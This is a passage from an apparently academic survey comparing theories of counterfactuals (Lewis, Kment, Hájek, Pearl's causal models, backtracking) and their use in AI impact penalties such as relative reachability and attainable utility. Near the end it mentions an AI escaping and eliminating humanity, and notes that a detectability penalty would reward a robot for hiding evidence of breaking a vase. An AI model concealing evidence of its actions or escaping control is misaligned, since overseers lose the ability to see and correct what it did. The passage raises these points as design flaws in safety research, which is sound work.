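Another reply is to count the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, as a fundamental law. The disturbed region in Elga's world gets larger the further back one goes, so that world would break this law on a large scale, and Lewis's first priority would exclude it. The drawbacks are that the law is odd, since it applies only to the beginning of the universe, and that the fundamental laws would no longer be the same for past and future.

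Jonathan Schaffer proposes counting match only in regions that don't causally depend on whether the antecedent is true. The state of the pan at 8:05 depends on whether Gretta cracks the egg, so agreement about the pan no longer brings a world closer. Dohrn considers this approach the most promising, but it would make Lewis's definition of causation in terms of counterfactuals circular. Schaffer accepts that he cannot offer such a definition, but replies that the arrangement of events could still determine both what causes what and which counterfactuals are true.

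All of these replies still use closeness to evaluate counterfactuals. Elga's egg example is an objection to Lewis's priorities for ranking worlds, and to his hope that they would explain, without mentioning past or future, why the past doesn't depend on the present.

### Jones's hat

Another example bears on Lewis's fourth priority, which gives little or no weight to approximate match. Tichý (1976), in *A counterexample to the Stalnaker-Lewis analysis of counterfactuals*, describes a man called Jones who always wears his hat in bad weather and chooses completely at random whether to wear it in fine weather. The weather is in fact bad, so he is wearing it. Intuitively, if the weather were fine, he might or might not be wearing it. But a fine-weather world where he wears the hat is more like ours than one where he doesn't, since he is wearing it here too. If that resemblance counts towards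 closeness, Lewis's analysis implies that he would be wearing it.

Even a little weight on the resemblance breaks the tie, because nothing else separates the two worlds. Tichý's example refutes closeness in the sense of everyday resemblance, but Lewis can deal with it, though only by giving approximate match no weight at all. The worlds then stay tied, and "he would be wearing his hat" is false, as it should be. Lewis hesitated to go that far because of the coin-tossing example known as Morgenbesser's coin.

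### Kment's lottery

Kment (2006) argues in *Counterfactuals and Explanation* that perfect match can mislead in the same way. He imagines a lottery draw inside a sealed box. When someone presses a button, a random device in the box sends a signal to one of two other devices, B or C. Whichever receives the signal picks the winning ticket at random, and a display outside the box shows the result. This time the signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins. If the signal had gone to C, would ticket 17 still have won?

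There seems to be no reason to think that 17 would still have won, and almost everyone Kment asked agreed. But Lewis's ranking implies that it would have, because his second priority favours worlds with a larger region of perfect match. If C happens to pick 17, the whole world outside the box goes on exactly as it actually did, while if C picks another number, the differences spread.

Now suppose you were watching the draw on television hundreds of miles away and had just turned down an offer to buy ticket 17. It seems true that if you had bought it, you would have won. Here we do hold the result fixed. According to Kment, this is because buying the ticket would not have affected the draw, so 17 would have won for the same reasons as it did. If the signal had gone to C, the win would have come about differently. He concludes that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer if and only if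 it has the same explanation in both.

This criterion replaces Lewis's distinction between perfect and approximate match. The match in Jones's wearing his hat doesn't count towards closeness, because in our world he wears it on account of the bad weather and in a fine-weather world he wears it by chance. The criterion also appears to handle Elga's egg, since our egg was not cooked by reverse rotting. Kment's revised list puts sameness of laws first, then avoiding big miracles, then match in facts that have the same explanation in both worlds, then avoiding small miracles.

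Like Schaffer, Kment has to give up defining causation in terms of counterfactuals. He also has to allow that laws of nature can have exceptions. Otherwise a world with a small miracle would have different laws from ours, nearly every fact in it would have a different explanation, and hardly any fact it shares with our world would count toward closeness.

Kment admits that his criterion needs more work. If one of the lottery's organisers had made an important call ten years ago on the other of two identical phones, this week's draw would presumably have come out the same, although its full explanation would have been slightly different. He also cannot handle John Pollock's example of a coat left in a bar overnight. One potential thief passes at ten and another at midnight, each with some chance of taking the coat, but neither does. Kment's ranking and Lewis's both imply that if someone had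 stolen the coat, it would have been the midnight thief, because a later theft leaves more of our history in place. Kment offers no solution. The lottery and the coat are both counterexamples to particular weights, and Kment still uses the closest worlds to evaluate counterfactuals.

### Implausibly specific answers

Hájek makes Pollock's problem more extreme with the case of someone who never clicked their fingers last year. The later they click, the larger the region of perfect match, so Lewis's second priority implies that if they had clicked at some time last year, they would have done so at the last possible moment, midnight on New Year's Eve. The same holds for everyone else who never clicked, so the ranking also implies that if they had all clicked at some time last year, they would have done so simultaneously.

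Lewis's ranking gives an even stranger result for a radioactive atom. It implies that if an atom that never decayed had decayed last year, it would have done so in the last second of the year. But an atom that decays during a given year is more likely to do so early than late, so the last second is the least likely one.

Lewis could avoid these results by requiring a great deal of perfect match instead of as much as possible. His Nixon argument supports only the weaker requirement, and Hájek points out that Lewis writes only of "a lot of" perfect match at that stage. The finger-click and atom examples therefore count against one of Lewis's weights, the one on maximizing perfect match.

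Hájek's next example, "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy," is harder to handle by changing the ranking. Nearly everyone he asked says the sentence is false. But we may well be more inclined to go to Rome and find it easier to get there, in which case the closest worlds where we are in either city are all worlds where we are in Rome, and the counterfactual comes out true. A different ranking might fix this case, but if it still puts some worlds ahead of others, Hájek can write an antecedent that covers both and a consequent that is true only in the nearer ones. The antecedent doesn't need the word "or", since he gets the same reaction by asking about great ancient cities on a river whose name begins with "Ti", which covers the Tiber and the Tigris.

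Defenders of closeness can cite an example from Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen: "If Spain had joined the Axis or Allies, it would have joined the Axis". This sounds acceptable, yet no one concludes from it that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Here people seem to consider only the nearer possibility. Hájek answers that the sentence itself rules out Spain's joining the Allies as a live possibility, whereas going to Baghdad remains one. Even if he is wrong about Spain, the sentence about Rome and Baghdad still sounds false. His objection applies to any ranking that lets us ignore more distant worlds, so it is an objection to closeness itself.

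### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek also has a more sweeping argument, based on chance. It isn't true that a fair coin I never tossed would have landed heads if I had tossed it, because tails was equally likely. He sees no reason to treat a one-in-a-million chance of another outcome differently. If you had let go of a cup, it would almost certainly have fallen, but an updraft might have lifted it or someone might have caught it. On his own theory, "if A, C" is true only when the chance of C given A was exactly 1 shortly before the time of A. So "if you had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false, as are most counterfactuals we assert. By this standard, "if the robot had stood still, the vase would have survived" is also false if the chandelier had some chance of falling.

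These counterfactuals would be false even if the laws of nature were deterministic, because how a coin lands depends on exactly how someone tosses it, and "if I had tossed the coin" doesn't specify that. Hájek accepts that they are false and explains our habit of treating them as true as loose talk. On his view, the counterfactual about the cup is approximately true, much as it is approximately true that France is hexagonal.

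When Lewis extended his theory to worlds with chancy laws, he added a rule that a remarkable coincidence makes a world less close even if it breaks no law. Without this rule, the closest worlds might include some where chance alone erases every trace of Nixon's button-press. Hájek objects that the rule endorses the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that 20 heads in a row would be remarkable enough and 19 would not. The rule then implies that if a coin had landed heads 19 times in a row, it would not have landed heads on the next toss.

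A contextualist can resist the sceptical conclusion without any rule about coincidences. Hannes Leitgeb counts a counterfactual as true when the chance of the consequent given the antecedent is very high, with the context setting how high it must be. The counterfactual about the cup is then true in an ordinary kitchen. Context could also explain why the sentence about Rome and Baghdad sounds wrong even if we would almost certainly have gone to Rome, since Hájek himself says that mentioning Baghdad forces us to take it seriously.

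This reply has a drawback, because true counterfactuals with the same antecedent can no longer always be combined into another true one. Suppose that a chance of 0.99 is high enough, and that each of 100 cups on a shelf would have had an independent chance of 0.995 of breaking if the shelf had collapsed. Then it is true of each cup that it would have broken, but it isn't true that they all would have, because the chance of that is only about 0.61. Hájek's requirement of a chance of exactly 1 avoids this problem, and so does Lewis's theory. Leitgeb rescues ordinary counterfactuals by using chances instead of a similarity ranking. The sceptical argument therefore still threatens closeness, unless defenders of closeness can justify ignoring worlds that had a real chance of coming about.

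### Two switches and a light

The arguments so far rely on the judgements of philosophers and the people they happened to ask. *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals* (Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion, 2018) tested a prediction of the closeness theory on a much larger group. The paper described a hallway with a light and two switches, A and B. The light is on when both switches are in the same position, and off otherwise. Both switches are currently up, so the light is on.

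The researchers recruited 2,299 native speakers of American English online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a wiring diagram and judged whether one of five counterfactuals was true, false or indeterminate. Each also judged a false control sentence, that the light would be off if both switches were down. The researchers discarded 38% of the responses, mostly from people who got the control sentence wrong, and kept 1,425.

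| If ... | the light would be ... | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch A was down | off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| switch B was down | off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| switch A or switch B was down | off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

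Most people accepted that the light would be off if switch A were down, and that it would be off if switch B were down. On any ranking of worlds, they should then also accept that the light would be off if the switches were not both up. At least one switch is down in each of the closest worlds where they are not both up. If A is down in one of these worlds, that world is also among the closest where A is down, because the switches are not both up in any world where A is down. The light is therefore off in that world. The same reasoning applies if B is down. The argument works whatever the ranking is based on, yet only 22% of participants accepted the conclusion.

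Each participant judged only one of the five counterfactuals, so the experiment could not directly show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, 66% of people accept the counterfactual about A and 65% accept the one about B, so at least 31% must accept both, which is still more than 22%. The true overlap is probably much larger, because anyone who accepts one has the same reason to accept the other.

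The awkward phrase "not both up" doesn't seem to explain the result. When Ciardelli and colleagues changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85% accepted that it would be off if they were not both up. They think people who suppose that A is down leave B where it is, while people who suppose that the switches are not both up treat both positions as open. The second group therefore also considers the case where both are down and the light is on, although it departs further from the actual situation. In their theory, we hold some facts fixed as background and let the others vary freely, with no preference for smaller changes. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, agrees that the results are a problem for similarity theories, but describes several wrong predictions that their theory makes.

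A contextualist could say that the ranking shifts from one counterfactual to the next. Moving two switches would then count as a bigger change than moving one when people consider A alone, but not when they consider "not both up". Ciardelli and colleagues see nothing that would trigger such a shift. "Switch A or switch B was down" and "switch A and switch B were not both up" mention the same switches and are true in the same circumstances, yet 69% of participants accept that the light would be off given the first, and only 22% given the second. If the ranking can shift with any change in wording, the theory predicts almost nothing about how the truth of one counterfactual bears on another. But a fixed ranking conflicts with the experiment however Lewis's weights are adjusted, so the results would then count against minimal change itself.

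## Can causal models replace closeness between worlds?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl evaluates counterfactuals with equations instead of a ranking of worlds. He found Lewis's miracles elusive and replaced them with "principled minisurgeries" on a structural causal model. The model's outside factors, or exogenous variables, get their values from beyond the model. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of outside factors and other variables. Most of the literature deals with acyclic models, in which no variable influences itself, directly or through others. In these models, the outside factors determine the values of all the other variables.

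To intervene on a variable is to set it to a value by replacing its equation, leaving its causes and all the other equations untouched. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a small example with three equations:

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := X + U_Y, \qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z$$

Suppose we observe that X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, and ask what would have happened if Y had been 3. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

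1. Infer the outside factors from what happened. Here $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$.
2. Intervene on the antecedent by replacing the equation for Y with $Y := 3$.
3. Recompute the other variables with the same outside factors. X is still 1, and Z is now $1 + 3 - 1 = 3$.

X keeps its value because Y does not appear in its equation. If the observations do not determine the outside factors, the first step gives a probability for each of their possible values, and the last step gives the probability of the consequent.

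Setting Y to 3 differs from learning that Y is 3. Suppose that each outside factor independently follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and we have observed nothing yet. Learning that Y is 3 should raise our estimate of X from 0 to 1.5, because a high Y is evidence of a high X, but if someone sets Y to 3, our estimate should stay at 0. Armstrong and Levinstein's footnote about an AI that is off because the city has lost power depends on the same difference.

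### Morgenbesser's coin

In Sidney Morgenbesser's example, a tossed coin lands heads or tails by pure chance. While it is in the air, someone offers you a bet on heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet, you would have won.

Lewis's ranking has trouble with this. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, discusses a version in which a gambler called Lucky bets heads and the coin lands tails. If Lucky had bet tails, he would have won. In one candidate world where he bets tails, the coin still lands tails, and in another it lands heads. Each world needs one small miracle to change his bet, and neither matches ours perfectly afterwards. The first has the same toss result as ours, while in the second Lucky still loses, and one can tell the story so that either resemblance has the wider consequences. If approximate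 match counts for nothing, the worlds tie and the counterfactual is false. So some approximate match seems to have to count here, although Tichý's example of Jones's hat required that none did.

A causal model gets both examples right. For the coin, let B be 1 if you bet, H be 1 if the coin lands heads and W be 1 if you win:

$$B := U_B, \qquad H := U_H, \qquad W := B \times H$$

You declined the bet and the coin landed heads, so $U_B$ is 0 and $U_H$ is 1. Setting B to 1 and recomputing gives $W = 1 \times 1 = 1$, so you would have won. The toss stays the same because your bet does not appear in its equation.

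Jones's hat does depend on the weather. He always wears it in bad weather, so we learn nothing from his wearing it today about how his random choice would have gone in fine weather. When we set the weather to fine, he might or might not be wearing the hat. Kment's lottery works the same way if the two devices have separate outside factors. We learn from ticket 17's win what device B picked, but nothing about what device C would have picked, so if the signal had gone to C, ticket 17 would have had only its ordinary chance of winning.

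These answers depend on what influences what. Schaffer observes that if Lucky had swatted the coin in mid-air instead of changing his bet, we would say only that he might have won. Schaffer also concedes that a real bet would slightly affect the coin's path by disturbing the air and light around it. People who notice this tend to take back their first judgement. A modeller can represent the revised judgement by adding the bet to the equation for the toss.

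### Causal independence inside a ranking

Schaffer tries to get the same results without giving up closeness. He applies the rule he used for Elga's egg, which ignores any match that causally depends on the antecedent. The result of the toss doesn't depend on Lucky's bet, so agreement about it counts. Whether Lucky wins does depend on the bet, so the rule ignores agreement about that, and the world where Lucky bets tails and wins is closest.

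The proposal also deals with Ryan Wasserman's variant of the Nixon case. A beetle sits in a sealed box with a button that would launch a nuclear attack, and a wire to the bomb is the only causal path out of the box. The beetle never touches the button, and something soon erases the whole box cleanly. Surely if the beetle had bumped the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a small miracle in the wire would be enough to restore a perfect match with our world, since the erasure removes every trace of the bump. By Lewis's priorities, a world where the bump starts no war is therefore closer than one where it does. Schaffer ignores the match after the bump because it depends on whether the beetle bumped the button.

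One drawback is that closeness now varies with the antecedent. A region that counts toward closeness under one antecedent may not count under another, so two worlds can change places in the ranking. Stalnaker required all selections to fit a single ordering, and some inferences between counterfactuals with different antecedents rely on this.

Noordhof (2005), in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, argues that Schaffer holds the wrong facts fixed. Suppose Fred takes his hat 90% of the time when it rains and 50% of the time when it is fine. Today it is raining, and he took his hat without noticing the rain. On Noordhof's reading of causal independence, the hat is independent of the rain, because the rain didn't cause him to take it and fine weather would not have been certain to make him leave it. Schaffer then has to accept that if it had been fine, Fred would have taken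 his hat, which seems false. Noordhof would hold fixed only facts whose chances don't depend on the antecedent. A causal model gives Noordhof's result for Fred if the weather appears in the equation for the hat, since the equation includes factors that could affect whether he takes it, as well as those that did today.

### How the logic of interventions relates to Lewis's

In 1998, David Galles and Pearl concluded that acyclic causal models add no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's framework. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), Halpern found that this claim needs two corrections.

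Acyclic causal models restrict which counterfactuals can be true together. Suppose three lamps are all off. A ranking can put the world where only lamp 1 is on nearest to ours, the world where all three are on next, and every other world further away. Then if lamps 1 and 2 were on, lamp 3 would be on too, and if lamps 1 and 3 were on, lamp 2 would be on too. But if lamp 1 were on, the other two would be off. No acyclic model can produce this pattern, because lamps 2 and 3 would have to influence each other. Halpern shows that acyclic models correspond exactly to a special class of closest-world structures. Within that class, the causal and closest-world theories agree on which sentences are valid, as long as each antecedent only sets variables to particular values.

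The second correction concerns models with feedback. Suppose the three lamps are wired in a circle, so that each is on exactly when the lamp before it is on and the lamp after it is off. If all three start off, they stay off. If someone switches on lamp 1, lamp 2 comes on and lamp 3 stays off. Switching on lamp 2 turns on only lamp 3, and switching on lamp 3 turns on only lamp 1. Every intervention on these equations has a unique solution, yet no ranking of worlds gives the same answers. Suppose lamp 1 is on in one of the closest worlds where at least one lamp is on. That world is also among the closest where lamp 1 is on, so lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But since lamp 2 is on, the world is also among the closest where lamp 2 is on, so lamp 3 must be on, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if we start with lamp 2 or lamp 3.

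Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant. Its antecedent contains "or", and their models could not express such antecedents. Halpern points out that a proof can use "or" in an intermediate step even when its premises and conclusion don't contain it, as the argument about "at least one lamp" does. He doubts that models like the circle of lamps matter much in practice, and knows of no interesting real situation that one captures. In an acyclic model, the world an intervention selects is also the closest one on some ranking. An acyclic model is therefore more a way of specifying part of a ranking than an alternative to closeness.

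### Antecedents that name no single intervention

The rest of the ranking matters when an antecedent can come true in several ways. Pearl illustrates interventions with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. If rifleman A had not shot, the prisoner would still have died, because the intervention leaves the captain's signal and B's shot in place. But "if A or B had not shot" leaves open whether the intervention should stop A, B or both. Lassiter notes that Pearl's theory doesn't cover complex antecedents, and argues that it can't compete with similarity as an account of language until it does.

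In *Interventionist counterfactuals*, Briggs (2012) extends the theory by considering every way of making the antecedent true. A counterfactual that begins "if A or B" is true when the consequent holds whether we intervene to make A true, B true, or both true. "If A or B had not shot, the prisoner would have died" is therefore false, since he survives if neither shoots. However, participants in the two-switches experiment treated "switch A or switch B was down" and "the switches were not both up" differently, which this rule does not explain because it treats them alike.

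Briggs's extension gives up two familiar inferences. One is the substitution of logically equivalent antecedents. "A did not shoot" is equivalent to "either A did not shoot and B did, or neither of them shot". The prisoner would have died given the first antecedent, but it is false that he would have died given the second, because we also have to consider the case where neither shoots. No ranking of worlds could distinguish the two antecedents, because they are true in exactly the same worlds.

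Modus ponens, the inference from "if A, C" and "A" to "C", also fails when C is itself a counterfactual. An example is "if rifleman A had shot, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died". To evaluate it, we first set rifleman A to shoot, whatever the captain does, and then cancel the signal. He still shoots and the prisoner dies, so the sentence is true. Rifleman A did in fact shoot, but it doesn't follow that if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died, because then neither rifleman would have shot. The inference fails because setting rifleman A to shoot, as he did anyway, changes no event but removes the equation that makes his shooting depend on the signal.

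For Lewis and Stalnaker, a true antecedent selects the actual world, so modus ponens can't fail. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* accepts Briggs's result that it can fail in causal-model semantics, and looks for another interpretation of counterfactuals that allows this. The failure is limited to counterfactuals whose consequent contains a conditional.

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, see no clear reason to accept Briggs's rule for "or". They return to closest worlds and adapt to them a definition of causation written for causal models. In one of their examples, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code, but he runs away and the bomb explodes. Each of the $10^{100}$ possible codes corresponds to a different intervention. The original definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion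 because one of these codes would have worked. On one version of the new definition, the verdict depends on which code he enters in the closest world where he stays, so running away is a cause if he knows the code but not if he doesn't. Halpern and Pass think this is arguably more reasonable, but they admit that the original verdict is arguably better if the code has only one digit.

A modeller could get the same result without closeness by adding a variable for what Bob knows and an equation that determines which code he would try. But the modeller would then have to decide what Bob would have done, which is the question the ranking was supposed to answer. Pollock's stolen coat example raises a similar problem. Lewis's ranking implausibly implies that the midnight thief would have taken the coat, while a causal model that includes both thieves doesn't determine which one would have taken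 it until the modeller adds a rule for "someone stole the coat".

### What the modeller has to supply

When an antecedent does name an intervention, the equations select the alternative to actual events, as Lewis designed his priorities to do. The alternative departs from actual events at the variable in the antecedent. Whatever doesn't depend on that variable stays the same, and the equations determine the rest. Nobody has to weigh a small miracle against a region of perfect match. Nixon's signal doesn't fail in the wire, because the equation from the button to the launch is still in force. Gretta's uncracked egg doesn't end up cooked, because the model has an equation from cracking to cooking and none for rotting in reverse.

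But the modeller has to supply the direction of these equations. Lewis rejected Analysis 1 partly because it stipulated that the past does not depend on the present. A modeller who writes equations only from earlier events to later ones makes the same stipulation.

The choice of variables can also hide a judgement of closeness. Someone who models the robot and the vase but leaves out the chandelier in effect assumes that it would not have fallen. Choosing the equations is harder, because different equations can fit the same data. Suppose a modeller gives Kment's two lottery devices one shared random factor instead of two separate ones. In that model, ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C. Both models predict the same frequency of wins for every ticket, whichever device picks, so we could not tell from any record of draws which model is right. Von Kügelgen and colleagues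 note that finding the probability of such a counterfactual requires full knowledge of the equations, which is hard to obtain in practice.

Ned Hall makes a related objection, which Briggs quotes. Hall regards causal models as useful for "selectively representing aspects of an antecedently understood counterfactual structure". On this view, we have to know which counterfactuals are true before we can write the equations. And if the equations record causal facts, Lewis's definition of causation becomes circular, as it does under Schaffer's proposal.

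This objection is serious if the aim is to explain what causation is, as Lewis's was. It matters much less to an engineer who wrote the simulator the robot moves in and can replace the robot's action with a no-op. The engineer still needs a deviation measure to score the outcome.

### Changing the outside factors instead

Pearl's procedure keeps the outside factors and replaces an equation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalise backtracking, which keeps all the equations and changes the outside factors instead. With backtracking, if rifleman A had not shot, the captain would not have signalled, the court would not have ordered the execution, and the prisoner would be alive. Under an intervention, the prisoner would be dead.

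Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two methods suit different tasks, with backtracking useful for diagnosis. They cite 2013 experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, who found that people backtrack more when asked about the causes of a supposed event than when asked about its effects, where most people don't backtrack.

Backtracking often leaves several alternatives open. In the example with X, Y and Z, Y can be 3 only if $U_X$ and $U_Y$ add up to 3. They are both 1 in the actual world, so at least one of them has to change. If $U_Z$ stays at −1, the possibilities include:

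| What changes | $U_X$ | $U_Y$ | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $U_Y$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only $U_X$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The equations permit all three, so von Kügelgen and colleagues bring back a measure of closeness. One option is to make an alternative setting $u^*$ of the outside factors less probable the further it lies from the actual setting $u$:

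$$P(u^* \mid u) \propto e^{-d(u^*,\,u)}$$

In their worked example, the distance $d$ is half the sum of the squared changes in the factors, each divided by a variance that measures how readily that factor changes. The expected value of Z is then $3 + r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the variance for $U_X$ divided by the variance for $U_Y$. The expected value is 3.5 if both factors change equally readily. It approaches 3, the answer under intervention, if $U_X$ hardly ever changes, and 4 if $U_Y$ hardly ever changes.

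Other distances give different results. If $d$ adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, all three rows of the table tie. If it counts how many factors change, the third row comes last. The modeller can also give weight to how probable the alternative was beforehand, or ignore the actual outside factors.

This distance is used to select alternatives, not to score outcomes. Ranking the alternatives is still not enough, because the answer is an average weighted by probability. Doubling every distance would leave the order unchanged but give remote alternatives less weight.

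Halpern and Pass get both kinds of counterfactual from a single ranking by varying what they hold fixed. If they add to the antecedent that the outside factors keep their actual values, the backtracking stops. Without an addition like this, backtracking can't show what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe three models in which X and Y always have the same value. X causes Y in the first, Y causes X in the second, and both depend on a common outside factor in the third. All three give the same backtracking answers, but intervening on X would change Y only in the first.

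## How do impact penalties measure the distance between outcomes?

The earliest deviation measures compared facts about the agent's outcome with facts about the baseline. Most later ones compare what the agent could still achieve from each.

### Comparing facts about the world

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with the difficulty that everything an AI does or leaves undone changes the world in some way, and the changes compound over time. It matters little if the US president's atoms end up slightly further to the left, and a great deal if the AI escapes and eliminates humanity. Comparing complete worlds would not help, because each of them either contains a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one case or the other. They therefore group worlds into cells, which they call coarse-graining. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on every item in a very long list of facts.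 The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

$$R = \max_w \, |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

Here $V_w$ is the list of values these facts take in world $w$, $X$ is the event that the AI starts, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't.

The facts don't need careful definitions. "The closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" could mean whatever signal a particular wire carries. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry noise, but that world would still fall into a cell based on the noise. But designers must leave out facts that depend too directly on whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use.

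When the penalty is the largest change in probability, adding facts to the list can weaken it, even though a long list was meant to strengthen it. Suppose the list contains only whether a vase is intact, which has a probability of 0.99 if the AI stays off and 0.5 if it starts. The penalty is 0.49. If we add the result of an unrelated fair coin toss, each cell splits into two equal halves and the largest change falls to 0.245. With twenty such coins it is below one in a million, although the vase is in just as much danger. Summing the changes over all cells would avoid this, since the total is 0.98 however many coins are on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of the maximum could work.

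They also propose measuring how much one learns from being told whether the AI started:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\; \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} |\mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup \neg X)|$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is a large set of utility functions, which should include approximations of whatever people may care about. $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of facts compatible with both $X$ and $\neg X$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is any selection from them. If the AI has a low impact, the expected value of each utility function should be nearly the same whether or not the AI started. This measure compares the value of the facts rather than the facts themselves, as attainable utility measures later did.

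A third proposal treats impact as detectability. If we cannot tell from any surviving evidence whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives a growing random sample of data about the world, perhaps 50 years after the AI may have started. They measure the share ρ of the data that the reasoner needs before the sample becomes, on average, more than ten times as likely under one hypothesis (the AI started, or it did not) as under the other. A high ρ means a low impact, so a penalty would have to subtract something like 1 − ρ, although their formula uses ρ itself. Such a penalty would also give an agent a reason to hide evidence of its actions. A robot that broke a vase and disposed of every fragment would receive a smaller penalty than one that left the fragments on the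 floor.

### Comparing what the agent can still reach

A penalty on every changed feature does not distinguish between moving a box and wedging it in a corner for good, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out. The difference is that the agent can move the first box back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

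$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

In this formula and those that follow, $R$ stands for reachability, not for a penalty. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 and a state two steps away has 0.81. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state the agent can never reach has 0.

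The simplest measure built on this is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all states, compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big)$$

The sum runs over every state $x$, and $n$ is the number of states. The "max" replaces every gain in reachability with zero, so only losses count.

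Attainable utility replaces the states with $m$ reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the agent's task:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |V_j(s_t) - V_j(s'_t)|$$

$V_j(s)$ is the maximum discounted reward of kind $j$ that the agent could collect from state $s$. Under certain conditions, attainable utility becomes a form of relative reachability if the set of reward functions has one for each state, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state.

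### One vase or three

Suppose a room contains three identical vases. At each step the robot can break any number of them or leave them alone, but it cannot mend them. There are four states, with 3, 2, 1 or 0 vases intact, and the robot can never return to a state with more vases intact. In the baseline state all three are intact. Let the discount factor be 0.9.

If the robot breaks one vase, it can never return to the baseline, so unreachability is 1. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability across the four states. Reachability falls from 1 to 0 for the state with three intact vases. It rises from 0.9 to 1 for the state with two intact vases, because the robot is already there, and stays at 0.9 for the other two states. The average loss is therefore 0.25.

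We need reward functions to calculate attainable utility, so suppose there are two. The first gives 0.1 per time step for each intact vase, as if the robot might want to arrange flowers. The second gives 0.1 per time step for each broken vase, as if it might want to make a mosaic. At this discount, a steady 0.1 per step adds up to 1. Breaking one vase lowers the attainable flower reward from 3 to 2 and raises the attainable mosaic reward from 2.7 to 2.8, because the robot gets its first shards a step earlier. The average size of the two changes is 0.55.

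| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability, losses only | Relative reachability, all changes | Attainable utility, losses only | Attainable utility, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 1.5 | 1.65 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum when the robot breaks the first vase. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity, and it affects an agent's behavior whenever its task requires an irreversible change. Suppose the shortest path breaks all three vases and earns 10, a longer one breaks a single vase and earns 9, and every path breaks at least one. With unreachability, the robot loses β on either path, so it takes the shortest one however large β is. With relative reachability, it takes the longer path once β exceeds about 2.2.

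Krakovna and colleagues found the same behaviour in a small grid world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down gets it stuck in a corner. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can still move the box later, but the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the original layout. Agents penalised for unreachability pushed the box into the corner with every baseline used, while agents with either of the other measures pushed it to the right.

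Lewis's ranking of worlds has a similar feature, although none of these papers mentions the parallel. A fingerprint ends perfect match as surely as a war does. This helps in selecting a world, but it is a defect in scoring an outcome, because an agent that has already done some damage has no reason to limit the rest.

The relative reachability penalty grows with the size of the effect, but how quickly it grows depends on how we divide the world into states. The example counted only the number of intact vases. If states also record which vases are intact, each vase doubles the number of states, and breaking one puts half of the remaining states out of reach. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is then $1 - 1/2^k$. This is 0.5 for one vase and almost 1 for a hundred, and the tenth vase adds less than 0.001. Attainable utility grows steadily in the table only because the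 flower reward happens to count vases.

### Penalising gains as well as losses

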